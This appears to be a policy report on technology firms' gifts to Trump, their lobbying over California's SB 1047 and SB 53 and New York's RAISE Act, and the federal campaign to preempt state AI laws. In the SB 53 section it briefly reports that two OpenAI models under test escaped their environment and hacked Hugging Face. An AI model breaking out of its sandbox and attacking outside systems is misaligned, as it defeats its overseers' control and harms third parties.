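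Companies often settle weak cases to save legal costs, but Trump, the plaintiff here, ran the government that was suing Meta and Google. Meta paid eleven weeks before its antitrust trial. Google settled in the month the Justice Department was asking a court to break up its advertising business. Each company had a reason to settle if it thought a personal quarrel with the president could do it no good, even if it didn't expect the payment to end its case.

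Amazon's payment for the documentary *Melania* is easier to measure because Disney also bid for it. Melania Trump pitched the film to Bezos when he visited the Trumps before the inauguration. Amazon agreed to pay $40 million, more than it had ever spent on a documentary. Disney's offer, the next highest, was $14 million. Amazon spent another $35 million promoting the film, which had earned $16.6 million in cinemas by early March 2026. The company says it licensed the film only because it thought customers would love it.

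Public Citizen counts as a gift the $28 million or more that reportedly went to Melania Trump herself. The $26 million by which Amazon outbid Disney is a better measure of the gift, since Disney would presumably have paid her a share too. Some of that $26 million may have been a commercial mistake, because Amazon had no experience of documentaries at that price and winning bidders often overpay.

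### Discounts as gifts and as marketing

In August 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offered federal agencies up to $1 billion in credits for its services through 2028. The same month, the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also offered its Claude model for $1, and Google asked 47 cents for Gemini. Musk's xAI followed in September with its Grok model at 42 cents for 18 months.

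A discount like this gives the government something valuable at once, and gives the administration savings to announce. A federal official said the AWS deal would help carry out Trump's plan for AI. The discount costs AWS much less than the headline sum, because AWS already owns the data centres and can serve an extra customer for far less than the list price. Agencies can spend the credits only with AWS, and they then move their records onto its systems, train staff to use them and get security approval for them. When the credits run out, switching to a rival means doing all of that again, so the agency will probably stay and pay the normal price.

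Microsoft did much the same under Biden. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported in 2024 that Microsoft had given agencies free security upgrades and consultants after a series of cyberattacks, and that many agencies then had to pay for the more expensive licences. In August 2025 Google and Microsoft agreed to give free AI tools and training to schools and colleges in California, whose governor, Gavin Newsom, is among Trump's most prominent opponents. Companies make such offers to buyers of any party, and Anthropic matched OpenAI's $1 price though it had given Trump almost nothing, so the chatbot deals are poor evidence of political alignment.

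### What the $653 million measures

Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* estimates that the industry has spent at least $653 million to win favour with Trump and Republicans. The figure combines $545 million in election spending, $35 million for the inauguration and $73 million for the Meta and YouTube settlements, the film and Microsoft's sponsorship at Davos.

Musk and his companies gave $361 million and Jeffrey Yass and his wife Janine gave $116 million, together 87 percent of the election money. Yass is a financial trader who counts as "Big Tech" because his firm owns a large stake in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. He gave heavily to Republicans and to campaigns for private schooling long before he had anything to ask of Trump about TikTok. The Brockmans gave $25 million, and the 14 other donors in the table gave about $43 million in total. Amazon, Apple, Google,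 Meta and Microsoft are not in the table, although Public Citizen mentions separately that Meta has put $65 million into a super PAC for state races.

The total is therefore a poor guide to what a typical technology company gave, because most of it comes from two billionaires. It is also out of date. Musk's gifts for the 2026 elections have since reached $486 million, up from the $70 million that Public Citizen counted, which would raise his share further. The total also understates the ballroom donations, because only Google's amount was public in the spring of 2026. The leaked list adds $80 million from Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, Amazon and Meta, which more than doubles the category of other payments.

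Microsoft's gifts of about $12 million over two years are only a little more than the $9.4 million it spent on federal lobbying in 2025 alone. Meta gave $28 million in gifts and spent $26.3 million on lobbying in 2025. Nvidia gave $27 million but spent only $4.9 million on lobbying. Nvidia depends on export licences, which the president can grant or refuse almost alone, while Meta and Microsoft need many different things from Congress, the courts and the states. Companies seem to give more to the president when more of what they want depends on him.

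### Threats before and after the gifts

Meta fits the protection explanation best. In a book published two months before the election, Trump accused Zuckerberg of plotting against him in 2020 and wrote that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he did anything illegal this time. Zuckerberg and his wife had paid for grants to local election offices in 2020, which Trump believed had helped Biden. Meta still gave its $1 million (Fortune, 2024). Before the inauguration, it also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosened its rules on what users may say about immigration and gender, and put the Trump ally Dana White on its board. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, Trump answered "Probably."

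Meta seems to have wanted more than to be left alone, because it also asked the White House to override state AI laws. Zuckerberg may also have welcomed some of the changes. He complained publicly that the Biden administration had pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid, and his staff described the old moderation rules as excessive. Still, he had years to change those rules, and he did it between Trump's victory and the inauguration.

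Amazon had a different reason to fear Trump. In 2019 the Pentagon gave Microsoft a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion that most people had expected AWS to win. Amazon argued in court that Trump had interfered because he disliked Bezos, who also owns The Washington Post. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021, before the court had ruled on that claim. In October 2024 Bezos stopped the Post from endorsing Kamala Harris. Hours after the news broke, executives from his rocket company, Blue Origin, met Trump. An editor who resigned called this a trade, but Bezos said that he had not known about the meeting and that there was no deal.

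By April 2025 Amazon had given its $1 million and bought the film. Then a news report said Amazon would show shoppers how much of a product's price came from Trump's tariffs. Trump angrily phoned Bezos, and Trump's press secretary called the plan a "hostile and political act". The same day, Amazon said that a team running its low-cost store had considered the idea but that the company had never approved it and would not do it. Trump told reporters that Bezos had "solved the problem very quickly".

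Amazon's past gifts did not protect it from the president's anger, and the company gave way within hours. If Amazon's statement is accurate, the company gave up little, because the plan was only an idea for part of its business. But a company that felt safe would have had no reason to rule it out so quickly. Any pressure Amazon put on the Post has also had limits, since the newspaper published the list that revealed Amazon's gift to the ballroom.

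### Federal cases after the gifts

Bezos came closest to giving a profit motive. In December 2024 he said he was very hopeful about Trump's energy for cutting regulation, and added, "if I can help him do that, I'm going to help him". His stated reason was that the country has too much regulation, which someone with nothing at stake could also believe. But Amazon did have a stake, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, was suing it in two separate cases.

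If the gifts bought leniency, it should show in the large federal cases. Trump's first administration opened two of them and Biden's opened the rest.

| Case | Opened | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department against Google, over its search monopoly | October 2020 | Government dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but still sought a sale of the Chrome browser. The judge refused the sale in September 2025, and the government appealed in February 2026 |
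| FTC against Meta, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | December 2020 | Trial in April and May 2025. The judge ruled for Meta in November, and the FTC appealed in January 2026 |
| FTC against Microsoft, over its purchase of the games company Activision | December 2022 | FTC dropped the case in May 2025, two weeks after losing an appeal |
| Justice Department against Google, over online advertising | January 2023 | Judge ruled against Google in April 2025. The government asked in September for a forced sale of its advertising exchange |
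| FTC against Amazon, over sign-ups to its Prime service | June 2023 | Amazon settled during the trial in September 2025 for $2.5 billion |
| FTC against Amazon, over its power in online shopping | September 2023 | FTC continued the case, and the judge set a trial for February 2027 |
| Justice Department against Apple, over the iPhone | March 2024 | Judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025, and the government continued it |

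The government kept pursuing the largest cases and appealed when it lost. Google and Meta won their most important victories from judges appointed by Barack Obama, after Trump's officials had argued against them. Public Citizen notes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thanked Trump at a White House dinner in September 2025 for his administration's part in the search case. Officials' only large concession had been to stop asking Google to sell its AI investments. They said a ban on such investments could have unintended effects on AI competition. Anthropic, in which Google owns a stake, had argued against the sale.

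Zuckerberg tried to settle the FTC's case against Meta by lobbying Trump and offering the agency $450 million, later raised to about $1 billion, The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025. The FTC wanted at least $18 billion, and the case went to trial. By then Meta had given $1 million, paid its settlement with Trump and changed its moderation rules, and Zuckerberg had met the president several times. These efforts gave him access to Trump, but Trump did not make the FTC accept his offer.

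The Amazon settlement can be seen as either tough or lenient. The $2.5 billion was one of the largest sums the FTC had ever won, and about fifty times the total Amazon had given Trump and paid for the film. But Amazon takes in that much revenue in about a day and a half, the judge had already ruled that it had broken the law in some respects, and a jury might have awarded more. Lina Khan, who had brought the case as FTC chair under Biden, called the sum a drop in the bucket.

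Officials showed more leniency in smaller matters that drew less attention. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew an order placing Google's payments business under its supervision, though it was cutting back its supervision of almost all companies at the time. Gail Slater, Trump's choice to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, had a reputation as a tough enforcer and left after little more than a year. Public Citizen believes that lobbyists with ties to Trump saw her as an obstacle to large mergers. Nobody can count the investigations that officials never opened, and a table of lawsuits that already existed in 2025 would miss them.

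The cases also cannot show how the government would have treated a large technology company that gave nothing, because Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, or their leaders, all donated to the inauguration.

Apple's tariff relief is the closest example of a favour a president gave through a personal relationship. In April 2025, the administration exempted smartphones and computers from most of its new tariffs on China, which saved Apple a lot of money but also benefited other manufacturers. In August, as Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on chips with exceptions for companies that invest in the United States, Cook raised Apple's investment pledge to $600 billion and gave Trump a plaque on a 24-carat gold base. Public Citizen says an earlier $500 billion pledge consisted mostly of Apple's normal costs. Trump had said of the executives at his inauguration, "They're not going to get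 anything from me." When Cook stepped down in 2026, Trump wrote that Cook used to call him now and then, and "I would help him where I could."

The law firm Holland & Knight has warned that a Democratic majority in Congress might investigate corporate gifts to the White House ballroom, settlement money for Trump's presidential library and contracts for companies with ties to the administration. The Tech Oversight Project has already asked Democrats to do this, and its list of companies to investigate includes Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

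## California and New York: lobbying over state AI safety laws

Companies made most of their requests to Trump in private, but their lobbying over state bills is better documented because legislatures publish each version of a bill and companies put their objections in letters. Between 2024 and 2026, Governors Gavin Newsom of California and Kathy Hochul of New York decided the outcome of three bills on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Both are Democrats who have clashed with Trump, so companies could not expect favours from them for supporting him.

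### SB 1047 and its opponents

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. According to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to take safety precautions before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

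The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the campaign against it grew over the summer. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website that let voters send their representatives a ready-made letter, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The startup funder Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Wiener called this "categorically false". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) traces the claim to a clause that made it perjury for a developer to lie to the state about how it designed or tested a model.

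Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better version of the argument in a letter to Wiener. It said executives would have to swear to the size of risks that nobody knows how to measure, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the lists useless. The firm also objected that AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, that anyone who modified a covered model might fall under the law, and that a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, could change the thresholds almost at will. These are reasonable complaints about the draft. The firm was much less convincing when it called the benefits to California "essentially nil" because federal law already bans bioweapons and hacking. Those bans punish attackers but don't require AI developers to take precautions, as SB 1047 would have.

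Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, The Markup reported. Meta gives its Llama models away for others to modify, and one of its executives, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and held companies to standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

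OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported the bill's aim, but that the federal government should handle risks such as biological weapons because it has the experts and the intelligence agencies. It quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, who feared that companies would leave the state or keep their models out of it. The point about expertise has some force, but Congress had passed no law on the safety of such models and the Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI. Relying on federal rules would therefore have meant having very few rules for the time being.

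Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented the bill as a ploy by large AI companies to shut out small ones. Transformer pointed out that no large technology company supported it, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were all either lobbying against it or belonged to trade groups that were. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI.

Musk backed the bill, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In July 2024, Anthropic offered its support if legislators made a long list of changes, including abolishing the Frontier Model Division, dropping a duty on cloud providers to check large customers, leaving contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and giving companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident (Anthropic 2024). Under Anthropic's proposal, the state would mainly police whether companies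 published a safety plan and told the truth about it. If a catastrophe happened anyway, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company was liable.

Legislators adopted many of these changes in August and replaced the Division with a Board of Frontier Models. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

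### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (Newsom 2024). He told the state Senate that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill would give the public a "false sense of security" because it selected models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it treated all uses of a large model alike, including harmless ones. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

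Most of the companies had complained that the bill regulated too much, while Newsom's main complaint was that it left out dangerous models. If that had been his deciding reason, he would have wanted a law that covered more developers. But SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, keeps the threshold of 10^26 calculations and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His stated reason therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The burden on the companies and the risk that they might leave probably mattered more to him. Earlier in 2024, he had warned that California could put itself in a "perilous position" if it regulated too much.

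Political donations do not explain the veto well. Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed Trump ten weeks before the veto, and Newsom still did what they wanted. Musk had endorsed Trump too, but he supported the bill and lost. A governor of California depends on the technology industry for jobs and tax revenue whether or not its leaders give him money. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had also urged Newsom to veto the bill, which made the veto easier to defend within his party, though polls suggested that 77 percent of Californians supported the bill.

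### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend an approach. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and Wiener wrote much of this into SB 53. Legislators then weakened the bill in early September, days before the final votes.

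| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before September 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers of models that took over 10^26 calculations and $100 million | Developers with revenue over $100 million | Developers of models that took over 10^26 calculations, with revenue over $500 million |
| **Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk** | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
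| **Outside audits** | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| **Highest penalty** | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| **Whistleblower protection for contractors** | Yes | Yes | No |

Committee staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", which is unusually direct evidence that lobbying changed the text of a law. Expert advice can explain why SB 53 relies on disclosure, but two of the changes went against the advice of Newsom's experts. Legislators removed the audits, although the experts had stressed independent evaluation. They also raised the revenue threshold fivefold, although the experts had cautioned against using company size to decide who is covered, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models.

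Removing the audits helped the largest companies, but raising the threshold did not, because they earn far more than $500 million. Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected to the revenue test and cited the experts' warning about DeepSeek. Their argument about risk was reasonable, but their large members also had a commercial interest in smaller rivals bearing the same costs.

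Trade groups opposed the bill this time, and Google, Meta and OpenAI are not listed among its registered opponents under their own names. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the weaker text came out (Anthropic (2025), *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*). The law contains most of what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. Companies write their own safety plans and have 15 days to report most incidents. The law creates no new regulator, does not require cloud providers to check their customers, and gives contractors no whistleblower protection.

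SB 53 lacks the clause on liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In its August 2024 letter to Newsom, the company had warned that if the law demanded only openness, companies could publish very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 lets the state fine a company that breaks its own plan, but not one whose plan is weak. Anthropic supported it anyway, arguing that it would make existing good practice a legal duty and stop developers from cutting back on safety to compete. A company sincerely worried about AI would want this, and so would one already paying for precautions its rivals might skip. Requests for slower incident reports and narrower whistleblower protection, by contrast, are typical of any regulated company.

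In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had already promised to do both, so it would have had little new to do. The final law includes a much stricter version, which lets a state agency accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's only if they are at least as demanding.

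A year later OpenAI wanted a tougher law. In July 2026 two models it was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, so the hack did not trigger the law. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily, and in August it asked California to make developers monitor models for such behaviour during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity.

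*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI software company, who thinks such rules could form a "moat" around OpenAI if they eventually applied to smaller developers. OpenAI made the same point to Newsom in 2025, when it wanted lighter rules, saying that large firms could absorb compliance costs and young ones often could not. But SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they would give OpenAI little protection from smaller competitors unless legislators lowered that figure. Within two years, OpenAI went from opposing a state law to seeking a way around one to asking for more state regulation. That fits the profit explanation, since OpenAI was by then paying for safeguards that its rivals could avoid. But it had also just learned from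 its own accident that an unreleased model can do damage, which would be an honest reason to change its position.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew heavy spending from AI super PACs. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill required safety plans, yearly reviews and reports of incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million after that.

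New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it the following year, which gives companies another chance to change the bill after it passes. Hochul proposed a complete rewrite, and for a time neither side would compromise, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Her proposal followed lobbying by the technology industry, according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). In December 2025 she signed the June text, and legislators agreed to replace much of it. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so the June version will never bind anyone.

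The clause that decides who carries the full duties changed like this, with an invented startup to show the effect:

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Test for the full duties** | Trained a model with over 10^26 calculations, at a computing cost above $100 million | Trained a model with over 10^26 calculations, and had revenue above $500 million the year before |
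| **Startup that spends $150 million of its investors' money on such a model and earns $40 million** | Full duties | Light duties only |
| **OpenAI, Google** | Full duties | Full duties |

The change did not help the largest AI companies, which are covered under either test. It helped well-funded startups and addressed Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 complaint about California's bill, in which the firm wrote that several of its portfolio companies had each raised well over $100 million to train models. The public lost some protection, because a model is no safer when the company that trained it has few customers.

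The largest companies gained from lower penalties, which fell to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. But legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, which is far shorter than California's 15 days, and obtained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes the result as narrower and less punitive than the June bill, but still one of the most consequential state AI safety laws.

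Hochul wrote that the June bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That could justify clearer definitions, and copying California's wording spares companies from meeting two sets of rules. But it does not justify cutting the maximum penalty by 90%, because the original figure of $30 million was already specific. Lobbying probably explains that cut better, although the reports show only that the industry lobbied before Hochul made her proposal, not which company asked for which change.

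Both governors also had political reasons to sign an AI safety law. Hochul faced re-election in November 2026. When she signed, days after Trump had ordered federal action against state AI laws, she wrote that the federal government did not care about protecting people from AI and that she did. Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A weaker law let them make these claims without a fight with the industry. Their ambitions may have helped the industry win concessions, but also meant it could not stop the laws altogether.

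### Meta's super PACs for state races

Meta began to spend heavily on state elections while SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still undecided. It announced a super PAC for California in August 2025 and another for races in other states a month later. The total has since reached about $65 million, two and a half times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025. State legislative campaigns are usually cheap, so even a small part of that money could greatly change a race.

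The money came too late to influence the veto of SB 1047. Meta's California super PAC could have worried legislators while they were weakening SB 53, but trade groups had been pressing for changes since at least July, so legislators may well have weakened the bill anyway. In early 2026 Meta funded one group that backed Republicans in Texas and another that backed Democrats in Illinois. Each party holds power in its state, so the spending fits a profit motive better than conviction.

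Illinois legislators still passed a safety law for the most powerful models in 2026. It is stricter than California's, and OpenAI supported it, according to The Next Web. Candidates who won there in 2026 do not take their seats until January 2027, so Meta's money could have affected the vote only through sitting legislators who hoped for its help or feared its opposition. Legislators' votes on later AI bills will be a better test of Meta's influence than the number of its candidates who won, because a donor can win most of its races by backing the favourites.

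## The campaign to override US state AI laws

While AI companies were negotiating over safety bills in California and New York, several of them were asking the federal government to override whatever the states decided. Federal preemption would undo the state laws the industry had failed to stop, as well as those it had only managed to weaken, and it would save the cost of lobbying in fifty state capitals. By December 2026, Trump had issued an executive order in the companies' favor, but Congress had not passed a preemption law.

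### What the companies asked for

In February 2025 the White House invited the public to suggest what should go into a new national plan for AI. On 13 March OpenAI proposed that developers voluntarily work with a federal body that tests models, and that the government exempt them from state AI rules in return. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. The same day, Google asked the government to override state laws on the most powerful models, and Meta and Andreessen Horowitz wanted much the same. Anthropic asked for government testing and tighter controls on chip exports, but did not ask the government to override state laws.

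OpenAI proposed a lopsided trade in which states would have given up rules they could enforce in court in exchange for a promise the companies could later withdraw. But OpenAI made the request publicly, six months before its president gave any money to Trump's super PAC.

### Two defeats in Congress

House Republicans went further than OpenAI had asked. In May 2025 they added a clause to Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. The clause set no federal rules in their place. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

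Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 of 100 votes. Its rules exclude measures that have only an incidental effect on the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states wanting a share of a new $500 million broadband fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Forty attorneys general from both parties had objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors objected too. Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, but she backed out a day later.

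On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. Still, the moratorium's backers had failed to hold a majority in a chamber where their party had 53 seats.

That autumn, House leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Trump supported them in November, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the idea, and Republicans including Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, attacked it. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill was the wrong place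 for preemption, and negotiators left it out.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, within days of that second defeat. He had the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He told the Commerce Department to list state laws it found too burdensome. States with such laws would lose their share of a federal broadband programme's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over once the networks have been paid for. He also asked the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state AI rules, and told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

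A president cannot cancel a state law. Federal law can override state law only if Congress passes it or an agency makes it under a power Congress granted, and Congress has passed no law on the safety of AI models for a state law to conflict with. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this argument within days of Trump signing the order. He was right about the limits of the president's power, but the order works through the courts, by sending federal lawyers to ask judges to strike down state laws.

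Those lawyers can argue that a state law burdens trade between the states so heavily that it breaches the Constitution. This argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farmers who bore the cost were in other states. They can also argue that the First Amendment limits how far a state can force companies to publish statements, which could threaten laws that rely on disclosure, such as SB 53. Withholding grants is also risky for the government, because courts generally allow only the conditions that Congress has authorised.

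There is little sign that legislators dropped bills to protect their broadband money, which could have made the order work as a threat even without a court ruling. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, found that state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. Illinois legislators passed their safety bill almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said of the president's threat that Illinois was "pretty independent".

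The same report found no indication that the White House had challenged a state AI law in court or withheld money, but it seems to have overlooked Colorado. Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which was meant to prevent discrimination by automated systems, and the Justice Department brought a case too. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis, a Democrat, had voiced reservations when he signed the original act and had wanted to change it ever since.

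The FTC did not vote until 1 July, when it agreed 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. According to the draft, a state law like Colorado's is preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Policy statements explain how an agency interprets the law, and judges are free to disagree. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a first court ruling on the FTC's theory or a Justice Department suit as something to watch for.

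### David Sacks and his investments

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when Trump signed the order, and stood next to him at the ceremony. He had publicly argued for preemption for months. The order required the task force and the Commerce Department to consult him, and directed him to help draft the bill for Congress. Like Musk, he was a special government employee, so he could keep his position at Craft Ventures, the firm he had co-founded.

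The New York Times reported on 30 November 2025, eleven days before the signing, that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings classed hundreds of these companies as software or hardware businesses, though they advertised themselves as AI businesses. His White House ethics waivers stated that he had sold or was selling most of his AI and crypto assets and that the rest were too small to affect his judgement. The Times noted that the waivers did not give the value of his remaining stakes or say when he had sold the others.

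Sacks called the article a "nothing burger". He said the reporters had spent five months moving from one accusation to the next as his staff disproved each one. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules, that the Office of Government Ethics had told him which kinds of AI company he had to sell, and that government service had cost him money.

Sacks has a fair point about the rules. He applied for waivers, while Senate staff found no sign that Musk had one. The count of 449 may also sound worse than it is, because almost every software startup now claims to use AI. However, a waiver makes it lawful to work on a subject despite a financial interest without removing that interest. How much Sacks stood to gain from preemption depends on which laws it covers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt startups from their main requirements, so overriding them would do little for his portfolio.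 Overriding laws on automated hiring, lending or health decisions could help many of the companies in it, and both the 2025 moratorium and the executive order were broad enough to reach those laws. The order does not single out companies he invested in, and Andreessen, Meta and Google also wanted the policy.

### Greg Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc.

The dates look bad for OpenAI. Altman and Brockman attended Trump's dinner for technology executives at the White House on 4 September 2025. On 12 September MAGA Inc. received $25 million from the Brockmans, according to its FEC filing, cited in Briefly's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*. Trump signed the order ninety days after the gift. MAGA Inc. disclosed the gift only around New Year, about three weeks after the signing, so voters could not have connected the events at the time.

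Brockman's gift came to nearly a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised between 1 July and 22 December, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*. It was also more than eight times what OpenAI, where he is president, spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025. His largest earlier federal contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. The couple gave another $25 million in autumn 2025 to Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC.

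But the events before the dinner matter more. OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in March, and House Republicans had written the moratorium in May. On 23 July Trump published his AI Action Plan, which told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding, and he said in a speech that day that the country needed a single federal standard. The order's threat to withhold money from states was already the administration's policy, at least in outline, seven weeks before the gift arrived. The dinner does not explain Brockman's interest in politics either, since he was named as a backer of Leading the Future when it launched in late August.

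The policy existed before the gift, though the gift may have helped sustain it. Many presidents would have dropped the subject after a 99 to 1 vote, but Trump pursued it again in the defence bill and then with the order. He had other reasons to persist, including Sacks's advice and his own belief that state rules would slow the country down in its race with China. The order also helped Google and Meta as much as OpenAI. Showing that the money mattered would require evidence that officials were about to give up in September and then changed their minds, and nobody has published any.

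Brockman says he gave out of conviction. In a post on New Year's Eve, he wrote that the United States must work closely with "builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" to develop AI responsibly and stay competitive. Gizmodo reports that he told WIRED he was serving a mission to make AI benefit everyone. NOTUS notes that he had argued for light regulation before he gave anyone millions, which supports his account. But a donor moved only by belief could have given in 2024, when Trump's victory was uncertain. Brockman gave to a president who was already in power, could not run again, and was deciding matters that affected OpenAI's income.

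Preemption may not have been Brockman's main goal. OpenAI is building enormous data centres and needs federal help with power supplies, and Briefly reports that the administration's cuts to green energy could delay some of that construction. Brockman was also one of many new donors. MAGA Inc. raised 96 percent of its money from people and companies that gave $1 million or more, many of whom stand to benefit from Trump's policies, according to the Brennan Center, a research institute at New York University. Such a donor may simply want goodwill to draw on later, and its influence would not be visible in any single decision.

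### The Great American AI Act

The White House sent Congress an outline for a law on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the outline "light on protection". On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more substantial proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act.

Their draft offered federal rules in return for the override. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and follow them, report incidents, submit to outside audits and hire a licensed private organisation to judge whether they had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. State attorneys general could have enforced these rules alongside the federal government. The draft would have authorised $100 million a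 year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests models, compared with the $15 million it has now.

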